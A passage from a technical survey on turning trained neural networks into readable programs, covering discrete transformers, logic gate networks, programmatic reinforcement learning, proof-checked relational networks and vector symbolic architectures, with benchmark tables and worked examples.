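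Lai-Dang and colleagues also tested the changes separately on Most-frequent.

| Changes to the original design | Accuracy (%) | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.44 | 1,334 |
| Sparsemax only | 73.61 | 920 |
| Mixed attention only | 77.34 | 896 |
| Positional values only | 76.26 | 1,028 |
| Sparsemax and positional values | 75.01 | 939 |
| All three | 80.80 | 894 |

Sparsemax shortens the programs but lowers accuracy when used alone. Mixed attention is the only change that improves accuracy by itself, and removing it from the full design lowers accuracy the most, by 5.8 points. In a second comparison, the figures for mixed attention on Double histogram are the same as those for all three changes together, so they may not show that mixed attention alone produces the whole gain.

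A larger network of the original design does as well on this task. Lee and colleagues trained one with four layers and 16 heads per layer, and its five runs scored between 80.9% and 82.4%. When they added the three changes to that network, its accuracy dropped sharply, as described earlier.

The change that helps accuracy most may also prevent exact conversion. If g is the proportion given to the matching table, a mixed head's attention is

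g × table's choice + (1 − g) × score-based shares

In their appendix, Lai-Dang and colleagues describe the conversion to code as essentially unchanged, although their printed code leaves out the scores and g. The conversion could still be exact if g always ended above 0.5 and the network then rounded to the position with the largest share. With g at 0.6, the position given by the table gets a share of at least 0.6, and any other position gets at most 0.4. With g at 0.3, the scores could give another position the largest share, and the printed program would then read the wrong position.

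Positional values also make it harder for the converter to list every total that a numerical head can produce. When each position contributes its own fraction, the total depends on which positions matched. Eight positions allow at most 256 different totals for a first-layer head, which a converter can still list, but 32 positions allow more than four billion.

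## The accuracy lost when a relaxed network is rounded to a program

Suppose a network adds up the outputs of ten units, each of which must end up as "always 0" or "always 1", and the correct total is 4. In the relaxed network, every unit gives "always 0" a share of 0.6 and "always 1" a share of 0.4. Each unit therefore outputs 0.4, so the total is 4 and the loss is zero. Rounding changes these shares to 1 and 0, so every unit outputs 0 and the total falls to 0, even though a perfect program exists in which four units output 1 and six output 0.

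This can happen even when each unit is more confident. If 100 units each give "always 0" a share of 0.96 and "always 1" a share of 0.04, the total is still 4 before rounding and 0 after. Gerlach uses this construction, increasing both the number of units and the certainty of each, to prove the result mentioned earlier that closeness to the program class gives no general guarantee.

Rounding fails here because it settles each unit separately, while the best choice for one unit depends on the others. Gerlach describes a remedy that settles the units in order. For each option at a unit, the method computes the average loss when the remaining units' options are drawn at random according to their shares, then keeps the option with the lowest average. With the ten units above, this produces exactly four 1s. In general, the result is at least as good as the average network drawn at random from the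 shares. But the number of ways to complete the network grows exponentially with the number of units, so computing exact averages is infeasible for large networks. Researchers instead try to train networks so that simple rounding does little harm.

### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang and colleagues make the choices discrete gradually. Their network, the Discrete Transformer, selects its inputs and appends its outputs as Transformer Programs do, but each variable in the residual stream is a single number instead of a category.

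An attention head takes one number as its query and one as its key. It converts each into a vector by interpolating between learned vectors, then scores the pair by how well the vectors match, plus a learned bonus that depends on the distance between the two positions. The value is the raw number, which the head cannot alter. Once the attention is hard, the head just copies a number from one position to another. Small feed-forward networks, each with two inputs and one output, do the arithmetic. The answer is a weighted sum of all the variables.

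Over 50 passes through the data, the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, or by about 9% per pass. The function that computes the shares shifts from Gumbel-softmax to sparsemax during training, as in Adaptive Transformer Programs. Only the choices of variables and positions become discrete. The small networks and the final sum keep ordinary real-valued weights, so turning them into code takes a second step.

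In that step, the converter tests two hypotheses about each attention head on validation data: that it reads a fixed number of places back, or that it reads the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each small network, the converter records inputs and outputs and runs symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits them. It then drops variables with very little weight in the final sum and traces the others back to the input. A few heads match neither hypothesis. In a network trained on bitwise AND, one such head had a disordered attention pattern, but no other part of the network used its output.

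One task shows how the pieces fit together. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the network must output 1 if exactly one of the last two digits is 1. Call the current digit x and the previous one y. The extracted program copies y from one place back and computes

u = 3.57 (x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56u + 0.17x + 0.17y

Multiplying out the first line gives u = 3.57xy − 1.46x − 1.46y − 0.01. Substituting this into the second gives 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01. Apart from small rounding errors in the printed two-decimal coefficients, this is x + y − 2xy, which gives 0 for two zeros or two ones and 1 for a one and a zero. The program is correct, but few readers would recognise it before simplifying it.

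### When the choices settle

Zhang and colleagues tracked two measures of how discrete the network had become. The first, structural agreement, is the fraction of variable choices whose leading option is already the one that leads when training ends. The second is the loss using only the leading options (the hard loss) minus the loss using the mixtures (the soft loss).

On the five plotted tasks, the soft loss fell first, and the gap between hard and soft loss closed slightly later, as structural agreement approached 1. The delay was clearest on the harder tasks. The networks therefore learned to give good answers with blended inputs before their choices of which inputs to read were fixed. Stopping training as soon as the soft loss levelled off could give a much worse program. Structural agreement compares the network with its own final state, so it always ends at 1 and shows when the choices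 settled, but not whether they were good.

Slower cooling helped when the network was larger than its task required. On a simulated spring, extending the cooling from 25 passes to 50 reduced the training loss from 0.0037 to 0.0000024, and 100 passes reduced it to 0.0000004. Some of this improvement may come from the longer training itself.

### What the Discrete Transformer's scores measure

The benchmark has 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and the extracted programs were perfect on 20 of them. For the other four, the table compares each program's squared error with the training loss of the network it came from.

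| Task | Program accuracy | Program's squared error | Network's training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide a binary number by 3 (div_3) | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Simulate magnetic dynamics (magnetic) | 0.02 | 112 | 112 |
| Check whether brackets balance (balanced_parenthesis) | 0.98 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Add binary numbers (bit_addition) | 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

The two errors are nearly equal in every row, so the networks were already wrong before they were converted to code, and the conversion added almost no error. These failures are search loss or expressiveness loss. On five further tasks, where the answers are not whole numbers (the height of a falling object, for example), the programs' typical error was at most 0.009.

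The scores are high partly because of the choice of tasks. Zhang and colleagues took most of them from the benchmark for MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks, and left out tasks whose rules the usual symbolic operators can't express, such as recognising palindromes. On tasks that require a running result, the network also receives its own earlier answers, so it can compute the parity of a string in one step per digit by combining its last answer with the new digit. The parity networks that Shaw and colleagues trained had to compute parity from the digits alone.

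MIPS is also the main comparison, and it was perfect on 21 of the 24 tasks. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes an ordinary transformer, so we can't tell how much performance the Discrete Transformer loses relative to one. But the results show that rounding can preserve almost all of a network's accuracy on small tasks that suit the program class.

Limiting each small network to two inputs made the search harder in at least one case. A two-layer network with this limit failed to learn the parity of three digits, and its typical error was 0.47, barely better than always answering one half. With three inputs allowed, the error almost vanished. Although Zhang and colleagues explain that the task needs a three-way interaction, training seems to have missed a two-input solution that the two-layer network had room for, in which the first layer computes the parity of two digits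 and the second combines it with the third.

### Networks made of logic gates

The formula x + y − 2xy also appears in a very different kind of convertible network. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) trained networks in which every unit ends up as a two-input Boolean gate. They wired the units at random and kept the wiring fixed, so training only chose the gates.

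There are 16 possible gates, because a gate must output 0 or 1 for each of four input pairs. To make the choice of gate trainable, Petersen and colleagues replaced each gate with a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1. The formulas treat the inputs a and b as probabilities of independent events. AND becomes ab, the probability that both events happen, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab, the probability that exactly one happens. Each unit has a score for every gate, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the 16 results. The units in the last layer are divided into one group per class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the highest total.

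When training ends, each unit keeps its highest-scoring gate, which turns the network into an ordinary digital circuit. The conversion is exact and automatic, but the circuit may not be readable. The largest one that Petersen and colleagues trained to classify small photographs had 5.12 million gates.

Rounding such a network can lower its accuracy in two ways, which *Align Forward, Adapt Backward* (Kim, 2026) measures separately. The selection gap comes from replacing the mixture with a single gate, and the computation gap comes from replacing that gate's formula with its truth table. For example, the formula for AND gives 0.36 when both inputs are 0.6, but a Boolean gate can only output 0 or 1. If the network's inputs are all 0 or 1, the computation gap disappears because each formula gives the same answer as its truth table.

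### How much accuracy rounding removes

Petersen and colleagues reported an accuracy loss of less than 0.1 percentage points on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Yousefi and colleagues later trained six-layer networks on eight sets of images. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly for five of those sets, averaged over five runs.

| Images | Relaxed network | Rounded network |
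|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.33 | 98.16 |
| Handwritten letters (EMNIST letters) | 91.43 | 91.04 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 90.37 | 90.00 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 52.04 | 50.72 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 23.86 | 23.10 |

The largest gap in their results was 3.05 points, on the CIFAR-100 training images, consistent with the figure of about 3% given earlier. The largest gap on test images was about 1.3 points, on CIFAR-10. The network classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly both before and after rounding, so checking only the training data would have missed this loss in test accuracy.

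Deeper networks had larger gaps, and those gaps took longer to close. In a 12-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, 49.81% of the units, most of them in the early layers, finished training with their probability spread over the possible gates about as evenly as in untrained units. Untrained units average many different gates, so their outputs drift towards 0.5, and the gradient shrinks at every layer on its way back to the early ones.

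Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, reduced this problem by starting each unit with about 90% of its weight on the gate that passes its first input through unchanged, so signals and gradients survive more layers. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) attributes the problem to the 16 separate scores instead, and describes gates with a quarter as many trainable parameters. Networks built from these gates converged in 8.5 times fewer steps.

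### Choosing one gate during training

Another approach, the straight-through method, uses the rounded network to compute outputs throughout training but takes the gradient from the mixture of gates. Suppose a unit gives AND a share of 0.6 and OR a share of 0.4, and its inputs are 1 and 0. The mixture would output 0.4, but the unit uses only AND and outputs 0. If the right output is 1, the unit's error is 1, while the mixture's would be only 0.6. A larger share for OR would raise the mixture's output, so the gradient raises OR's score. Once OR's score passes AND's, the unit's output changes from 0 to 1.

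Yousefi and colleagues combined this method with Gumbel noise, so that the network sometimes uses lower-ranked gates. On CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the rounding gap by 98% and left no undecided units. It also reached the standard network's best accuracy about 4.5 times faster. The standard network was still improving when its 48 hours of training ended, so part of its gap may come from stopping early.

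They attribute much of the benefit to the noise. Averaged over the noise, the training loss is approximately

noisy loss ≈ loss + π² / (12τ²) × curvature

where τ is the temperature and the curvature measures how sharply the loss bends around the current scores. Minimising the noisy loss should therefore lead to flatter regions, where changing the scores slightly makes less difference to the loss.

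Kim tested this explanation by training networks with and without noise, using either a mixture of gates or a single gate. The images were MNIST digits in pure black and white, which removes the computation gap. The table gives the remaining gap in percentage points at a temperature of 2.

| Output during training | Noise | Largest gap during training | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | No | 24 | 0.6 |
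| Mixture | Yes | 40 | 2.1 |
| Single gate | No | 0 | 0 |
| Single gate | Yes | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Using a single gate nearly eliminated the gap, while adding noise to a mixture of gates widened it. Yousefi and colleagues had found that noise alone reduced the gap in their deeper networks on CIFAR-10, so the effect of noise may depend on the network or the images. Both sets of experiments support using a single gate during training.

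Kim also found that combining noise with single gates can fail badly at low temperatures, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as low as 18.9%. Yousefi and colleagues reached 56.6% with the same combination at a temperature of 0.05, the lowest Kim tried. But their network needed about 600,000 training steps to come within a point of that score, and Kim trained for 60,000, so slow learning may explain some of the failure. Kim's remedy, CAGE, starts with a high temperature for the gradient and lowers it as the units settle. With CAGE, accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by at most 0.6 points across the temperatures tested.

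### Removing the gap doesn't always improve the program

A network with no rounding loss can still be a poor program, because the loss may appear earlier, as search loss. In Kim's experiments on CIFAR-10, all six methods, including ordinary mixtures at 58.2%, produced rounded networks with accuracies between 58.0% and 58.6% at their best temperatures. Using single gates eliminated the rounding loss and, with CAGE, made the results much less sensitive to temperature, but it hardly improved the best program.

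Gerlach found a modest benefit from fixing gates partway through training, so that the network can adapt to them. In one small network, fixing all the gates at once gave 66.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.63% for simple rounding at the end of training. In three others, the gain was between 0.7 and 1.6 points. CAGE, which should leave no selection gap, scored 1.3 points below simple rounding in the first network and about 0.6 points above it in the others.

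A more careful schedule, which fixed each gate when the gradient predicted that doing so would lower the loss, did no better than fixing every gate at once. The predictions were fairly accurate, and much better than judging by how undecided a unit was, but only for the gate that the unit already preferred. When Gerlach used the gradient to pick a different gate, the loss often increased, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and switching gates is usually a large one.

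### Accuracy compared with ordinary networks

On MNIST, the logic gate network that Petersen and colleagues trained in 2022 got 98.47% of digits right, and an ordinary network with 22.6 million weights got 98.40%. The logic gate network needed 384,000 one-bit operations per image, while the ordinary network needed about 45 million operations on decimal numbers.

On CIFAR-10, with colours reduced to four levels per channel, an ordinary network reached 50.79% accuracy and a logic gate network with 512,000 gates reached 57.39%. The largest logic gate network, given images with 32 levels per channel, reached 62.14%. The best published fully connected networks, which use full colour and additional training techniques, reached between 65.8% and 74.3%. Petersen and colleagues estimate that the one at 65.8%, which was 3.7 points more accurate than the largest logic gate network, would take about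 100 times as long per image as that network on current graphics processors.

The savings come only after training, because until then every unit has to evaluate all 16 gates with ordinary arithmetic. A network of 5 million gates took 90 hours to train on one graphics card.

Much of the shortfall on photographs came from the random wiring, which ignored where pixels were in the image. The 2024 version applies the same small tree of gates everywhere in the image, as ordinary convolutional networks do with filters. It reached 86.29% on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates and was 29 times smaller than the previous best circuit-like network of similar accuracy. Ordinary convolutional networks passed 95% about a decade ago, although they use far more computation. Rounding probably explains little of that difference, since the measured gaps after training are mostly below two points.

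## Returning to the program class by projection or by proof

Rounding works only if a network consists of choices that can each be fixed to a single option, and an ordinary network has no such choices. One way to get a program from an ordinary network is projection, which searches for the program that behaves most like the network. Another is to keep the network and prove that a logical formula describes it exactly.

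### Programs that imitate a trained driver

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards rather than correct answers. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, to increase the reward it earns. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) wanted policies that were short programs. They trained an ordinary network to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and then searched for a program that imitated it, a method they call Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS).

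A template limits the search to programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard tool in engineering. A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target and adds up three terms: the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. One program that NDPS found for the accelerator amounts to this:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:
    target = 0.44
else:
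    target = 0.40
acceleration =  3.97 × (target − rpm)
             +  0.01 × (sum of target − rpm over the last 5 readings)
             + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm)
```

If the engine speed has held steady at 0.42 and the car is on the centre line, the result is 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0804, so the car speeds up. Away from the centre line the result is −0.0804, and the car eases off. The program uses two of the 29 available sensors.

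The search starts from a recorded lap by the network. It tries programs with a structure similar to the current one, tunes their numbers to match the network's actions, and keeps the closest match. It then drives a lap with that program and adds to the recording the action the network would have taken in each situation. An imperfect program soon gets into situations that the network never reaches, such as heading for a wall. Without the added data, the search found no program in twelve hours that could complete the race. It also failed without the template.

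On the easier of two tracks, the program averaged 61.6 seconds per lap and the network 54.3. On the harder one, Aalborg, the program took 158.9 seconds, 45% longer than the network's 109.7. A network trained without regard to the program class may learn manoeuvres that no program in the class can copy.

### Projecting again and again

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by returning to the program class repeatedly during training. Their method, PROPEL, works as a loop:

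1. Start with a program π. In the main driving experiments, this was a simple hand-written controller that finished every track very slowly.
2. Lift the program into a larger class by adding a neural network f. In situation s, the combined driver's action is h(s) = π(s) + λf(s), where λ is a small number.
3. Hold π fixed and train f by gradient descent to improve the combined driver.
4. Project by searching for a program that imitates h, again collecting corrections while the program drives. This program becomes the new π, and the loop returns to step 2.

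"Nearest" here refers to behaviour instead of weights. Each projection discards the network, so the final program needs no decompiling.

Projection can also discard what the network has learned, as rounding undid the gradient steps in the earlier two-input example. But PROPEL usually takes many gradient steps before each projection, and its driving programs contain real-valued constants that can change slightly to preserve small improvements.

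Verma and colleagues prove a bound on how far the programs fall short. Let ε be the projection error, meaning the distance between the program that imitation finds and the true nearest program. Let T be the number of rounds, η the step size, σ the noise in the gradient estimates and β their bias. Leaving out constants, the average cost of the T programs exceeds the cost of the best program by at most

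(1/T + ε)/η + ησ² + β

Small steps make projection error more harmful, because each round then makes little progress to set against it. Large steps amplify the noise. The best compromise is η = √(1/T + ε)/σ, which turns the bound into

σ√(1/T + ε) + β

up to a constant factor. With σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and no bias, this is 0.33 after 10 rounds and 0.14 after 100, but it never falls below 0.1. Projection errors therefore don't pile up from round to round, but they do leave a floor, and halving that floor requires a quarter of the projection error.

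The bound compares the programs with the best program, not the best network, so it limits search loss but not expressiveness loss. A class could have no projection error and still contain only programs that drive badly. The proof also assumes that the cost is convex, or bowl-shaped, over the space of policies, and that the class contains any blend of two of its programs. Random mixtures of programs would satisfy the second condition, but single driving programs don't.

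### Lap times with and without the restriction

The main experiments used five tracks and 25 runs per method. The table gives the median lap time in seconds, with the percentage of runs that crashed in parentheses. An entry of "Crashed" means that more than half of the runs crashed. The last column covers a different program class, decision trees, which choose an action by a series of yes-or-no tests.

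| Track | Network | Program, imitated once (NDPS) | Program, PROPEL | Tree, PROPEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 (24) | 108.3 (24) | 93.7 (4) | 78.3 (4) |
| E-Road | 89.7 (28) | 126.8 (28) | 119.2 (4) | 79.4 (4) |
| Aalborg | 101.1 (40) | 163.3 (40) | 147.3 (12) | 109.8 (16) |
| Ruudskogen | crashed (68) | crashed (68) | 124.6 (16) | 118.8 (24) |
| Alpine-2 | crashed (92) | crashed (92) | 256.6 (16) | 236.0 (36) |

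On the three tracks that the network usually finished, PROPEL's programs were 19%, 33% and 46% slower than the network. The trees from the same loop matched or beat the network on two of these tracks and were 9% slower on the third. Much of the programs' lost time therefore seems to come from their language, or the difficulty of searching it, and not from returning to a program class as such.

PROPEL's success on the two hardest tracks depended heavily on its starting point. When Verma and colleagues started it from trained networks instead of the hand-written controller, it crashed in 68% of runs on one track and 92% on the other, the same rates as the networks.

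Two simpler control problems give a cleaner test of repeated projection, because the network learned both reliably. Higher scores are better in both. On the task of driving an underpowered car up a mountain, the network scored 97.2, a program made by imitating a network just once scored 67.0, and PROPEL's program scored 95.6. On the task of swinging a pendulum upright, the corresponding scores were −132.7, −435.7 and −187.7.

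Some newer methods relax the program itself and train it by gradient descent. *DiPRL* (2026) adds a penalty during training to reduce the rounding loss.

### Unseen tracks

If programs handle new situations better than networks do, that would make up for some of their lost performance. In the 2018 experiments, the network crashed on all four tracks it had not trained on, while the programs finished all four.

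PROPEL's results were less one-sided. Training on each of the five tracks and testing on the other four gives 20 combinations. PROPEL's programs usually finished in 10, its trees in 5 and the networks in 2. But the networks usually crashed on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 even when they had trained there, so the eight combinations that use those tracks for training are poor tests of generalisation. In the other 12, the programs usually finished in 5, the trees in 3 and the networks in 2.

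Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs coped with new tracks because they drove slowly, so they retrained the networks with half the reward for forward speed and the same penalties for moving sideways or leaving the centre line. Of 15 networks trained on Aalborg, 4 learned to complete it, and all 4 also finished both new tracks. Those 4 averaged 2:24 on Aalborg, still faster than the program's 2:38. Of 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to complete it. About three quarters of those 13 finished one new track, and 69% finished the other.

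These results undercut the claim that programs generalise better because they are programs. The networks were still unreliable, since 28 of the 45 never learned their training track, while all three NDPS runs finished the new tracks.

Rajabpour and colleagues also retested Karel, a set of tasks for a robot on a grid. Earlier networks trained on small grids had mostly failed on 100-by-100 grids. A simpler network, whose only inputs were the neighbouring cells and its own last action, much like the programs' inputs, solved four of the five tasks perfectly at the larger size. On a parking task, two of 30 programs and none of 15 networks handled all 100 test positions, but the average success rate was 16% for the programs and 18% for the networks.

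Programs still clearly outperformed networks on a maze with few walls to follow. A search guided by a language model produced a standard path-finding algorithm that solved every test maze, while networks with memory averaged 0.11 out of 1. However, the comparison was uneven, since the program reads the positions of the goal and every wall, whereas the maze is supposed to be hard because the agent can sense only nearby cells.

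*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2026) re-examines the racing, Karel and parking tasks and concludes that networks can match or exceed programs out of distribution (OOD), meaning in situations unlike those they were trained on. According to the paper, generalisation requires both a class that contains a policy that generalises and a search that can find it. Failure to meet the first requirement corresponds to expressiveness loss and failure to meet the second to search loss, both measured in unfamiliar situations.

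### Proving what a network computes

PROPEL ends with a program because it discards the network. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) keep the network and try to prove which rule it follows. Their system, Neural NP4G, learns relations in family trees and graphs from examples, such as whether a person has a father or whether one node can reach another within six links. A network with a proof can be used to build later ones. For example, the network for "has a sister" builds on the one for "is a sister of".

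Each network gives every object, or every pair of objects, four values, each +1 or −1. It then combines these with information from related objects, such as whether any of them has a certain value or how many do. A small circuit with 12 hidden units uses the result to set new values of +1 or −1.

Training decides which connections the circuit keeps. Each possible connection has a trainable number z and a gate:

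p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the gate is open if p > ½

The network runs with its gates fully open or closed, while the gradient comes from p, as in the straight-through method described earlier for logic gates. The weights on open connections are still ordinary real numbers, so hard gates alone don't make the network convertible.

The converter turns those weights into a formula by working through every possible case. For each case, it computes a lower and an upper bound on every number inside the network, rounding outwards so that the true value stays between them. If the lower bound on the final score is at or above zero, the answer is yes. If the upper bound is below zero, the answer is no. Otherwise, the conversion fails. The formula consists of all the cases in which the answer is yes.

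One network for "has a father" has only two cases. When a person has no father, its four values are all +1. When there is a father, the last two change to −1. The final score is a weighted sum of the four values plus a constant:

```
no father:  2.32 + 2.32 − 4.79 − 7.13 − 1.16  ≈  −8.4   (no)
father:     2.32 + 2.32 + 4.79 + 7.13 − 1.16  ≈  15.4   (yes)
```

The scores look safe, but one intermediate step is sensitive to small changes. In the no-father case, the third value is +1 because the number that determines it lies between 0.0047 and 0.0048. If that number had been slightly below zero, the score would have been about 1.1, and the network would have answered yes for everyone. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round.

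A finite list of cases can cover graphs of any size because the network caps its counts. Each counted object adds about 0.482 to a total that stops at 8, so 17 objects reach the cap and any more have no further effect.

A second check compares the formula with the target rule. If two formulas of the permitted kind disagree anywhere, they also disagree on a small example that contains only the objects one of them refers to, so the checker can try all such examples. One network tested whether a node was reachable within six links by looking for a path of up to two links followed by one of up to four. The target rule had these parts in the opposite order, and the checker proved the two rules equivalent.

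The shortcut fails when a formula contains "not linked to", because shrinking an example can remove a link and make that condition true. The checker reports many such formulas as inconclusive.

### Error-free networks without a proof

Hara and Watanabe made ten attempts at each of 14 tasks. They obtained a proof in 74 of 100 attempts on the ten primary tasks and in 22 of 40 on the four auxiliary tasks, which supply building blocks. For eight of the tasks, the table shows how many attempts had each outcome. The last column gives the number of networks that made no errors on validation or test data.

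| Task | Proved correct | Counterexample found | Inconclusive | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a father | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Grandparent | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Uncle | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Maternal great-uncle | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Reachable within six links | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Exactly two outgoing links | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Sister | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Brother | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

The gap is widest on the Sister task, where only one of the six error-free networks had a proof. Across all the tasks, 108 attempts ended with an error-free network and 96 of those had a proof, so about one in nine went unproved. The other 32 attempts without a proof ended with networks that made errors on the data, so poor training caused most of the failures.

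None of the 12 unproved error-free networks had a known counterexample when the experiment ended. Hara and Watanabe later examined three of them, all from tasks that count outgoing links. Two were wrong whenever every node in the graph was red. Each node in the data was red with probability one quarter, so even a ten-node graph would be all red only about once in a million graphs, and the mistake never showed up in testing. The third network was correct, but its formula included a redundant count that the checker could not simplify.

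The other nine, including all five from the Sister task, remain unresolved because their formulas contain negations that the checker does not support. The gap between error-free and proved networks therefore comes partly from hidden mistakes and partly from the checker's limits.

Seeking a proof also changes training. The system removes connections to reduce the number of cases, and if the first check fails, it adds a penalty that pushes uncertain numbers away from zero. Even so, 34 of the 294 checks exceeded the limit of 30 minutes or 6 gigabytes of memory, although later checks in the same attempts finished within those limits.

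Hara and Watanabe trained no unrestricted network on the same data, so it is unknown how much accuracy their approach loses. An earlier design, Neural Logic Machines, reached its training target in 9 of 10 runs on Uncle and 6 of 10 on six-link reachability, while Hara and Watanabe obtained 4 and 2 proofs on these tasks. But Neural Logic Machines used different data, and a low training loss is a much weaker standard than a proof.

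### Training on counterexamples

A failed check can produce a counterexample, which is an obvious thing to train on. Hara and Watanabe didn't do this in the main experiment but tested it separately on two small tasks: reversing the links of a graph, and making every link run both ways. Each network had three hidden units, was given one graph of three nodes and trained for at most 600 steps, with a check every 200.

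An exact check was easy because the answer for a pair of nodes could depend on only four yes-or-no facts, giving 16 cases. When counterexamples from this check were used in further training, the number of proved networks rose from 5 to 8 out of 10 on the first task and from 2 to 5 on the second. These gains are uncertain because there were only ten runs of each kind.

Weaker checks accepted wrong networks. One tested only general properties, such as whether adding links could change an answer from yes to no. With feedback, it accepted all 20 networks, though 12 were wrong. Another compared each network's answers with the correct ones on eight fixed graphs. It accepted 2 wrong networks on the first task, but on the second, training with it produced 7 correct networks, more than the exact check did. A weak check can therefore supply useful training examples even though passing it is little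 evidence that a network is correct.

### The need for a known rule

A proof of correctness requires a rule to compare the network with. In the main experiment, the checker already had the target formula, so someone could have compiled it directly. Hara and Watanabe list this as a comparison still to be made. When nobody knows the rule, which is the usual reason to train a network, only conversion to a formula would remain an option.

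The conversion succeeded more often than the proof. It finished in all 26 attempts where the proof was inconclusive, so at least 122 of the 140 final networks have a formula that matches them exactly. The raw formulas varied greatly in length, from 34 to 355,428 characters among ten networks that learned to detect whether a node links to a red one. Automatic simplification reduced all ten to the same 34 characters.

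## Vector symbolic architectures

Compiled transformers are wide partly because Tracr gives every value of every variable its own slot. Vector symbolic architectures instead store many variables on top of one another in one long vector and can read each one back with some noise. Most work on them has come from cognitive science, where researchers use them to model how a brain might handle symbols.

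### Storing a record in one vector

Each symbol, such as "colour" or "red", gets a random vector of n entries, each +1 or −1. Binding joins two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry. The product resembles neither of them, but multiplying it by one gives back the other exactly, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. With eight entries:

```
colour                     +  +  −  −  +  −  +  −
red                        +  −  +  −  −  −  +  +
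colour × red               +  −  −  +  −  +  +  −
colour × (colour × red)    +  −  +  −  −  −  +  +
```

Superposing adds several bound pairs together, so a large red square becomes

S = colour × red + shape × square + size × large

Unbinding multiplies S by "colour", which gives "red" plus two leftover products that look like random noise. Clean-up then scores this result against every vector in a stored vocabulary and picks the best match. The score is the dot product divided by n, so a vector scores 1 against itself.

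Suppose n is 1,000 and S holds k pairs. A leftover product agrees with any given vocabulary vector on about half of its entries, and its score is typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, above or below zero. The leftovers add up like steps in random directions, so together they contribute noise of about √(k/n) to each score. With this noise, the right answer scores about 1 and a wrong one about 0.

| Pairs in the sum | Right answer | A wrong answer | Highest of 1,000 wrong answers |
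|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 ± 0.09 | 0 ± 0.10 | about 0.3 |
| 100 | 1 ± 0.31 | 0 ± 0.32 | about 1.0 |

Clean-up almost never fails with 10 pairs, but with 100 pairs and a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, it picks the wrong word about half the time. Vectors of 10,000 entries would bring the noise back down to 0.10, so the number of pairs a vector can hold grows in proportion to its length. A record of ten variables with 1,000 possible values each would take 10,000 slots in Tracr's layout, but it fits in a vector of 1,000 entries with this method.

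Binding two vectors gives the same product in either order, so binding alone can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Permuting solves this by rearranging a vector's entries in a fixed way, for example by shifting every entry one place to the right. The shifted vector looks unrelated to the original, and shifting it back recovers the original exactly. To record the order of words in a sentence, one can leave the first word's vector unchanged, shift the second once and the third twice, and then add the three vectors.

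### Tensor products and holographic reduced representations

Paul Smolensky's tensor products, from 1990, avoid the noise but take more space. Binding a role such as "colour" to a filler such as "red" means multiplying every entry of the role's vector by every entry of the filler's and keeping all the products in a matrix. The matrices for several pairs are then added together. If the roles are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying the sum by a role returns its filler exactly. If two roles have a dot product of 0.1, the result also contains a tenth of the other filler. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), each filler gets its own row, which is the layout Tracr uses.

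Binding two vectors of 1,000 entries with the tensor product produces a million numbers, and binding a third produces a billion. *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (2023) shows that the other binding methods derive from the tensor product, and that none can shrink it while keeping unbinding perfectly accurate. The +1/−1 method, for instance, keeps only the diagonal of the matrix formed by the tensor product of two vectors.

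Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the 1990s, use all the products but add them up in groups. Their vectors have random real entries with mean 0 and variance 1/n. For vectors a and b with three entries, binding gives

```
entry 0:   a0·b0 + a1·b2 + a2·b1
entry 1:   a0·b1 + a1·b0 + a2·b2
entry 2:   a0·b2 + a1·b1 + a2·b0
```

Circular convolution binds two vectors of length n into a third of the same length. Plate's usual unbinding method is inexact even for a single pair. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) calls this error unbinding noise.

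### In what sense these are program classes

Lists, trees and tables can be built from bound pairs, and a program's source code is a tree. Given a vocabulary and a way of encoding trees, every program corresponds to a particular vector. Decompiling a vector means unbinding its parts one at a time and cleaning up each result. The process is automatic, but it requires the original vocabulary and sufficiently low noise.

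Clean-up also acts as rounding. If training moves a stored vector slightly, clean-up still returns the same symbol, so small drifts are harmless. But because small changes don't affect its output, hard clean-up provides no useful gradient for gradient descent.

A program can be stored either in the vectors that a fixed network processes or in the network's own weights. The next two systems take one approach each.

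### A Lisp made of vectors

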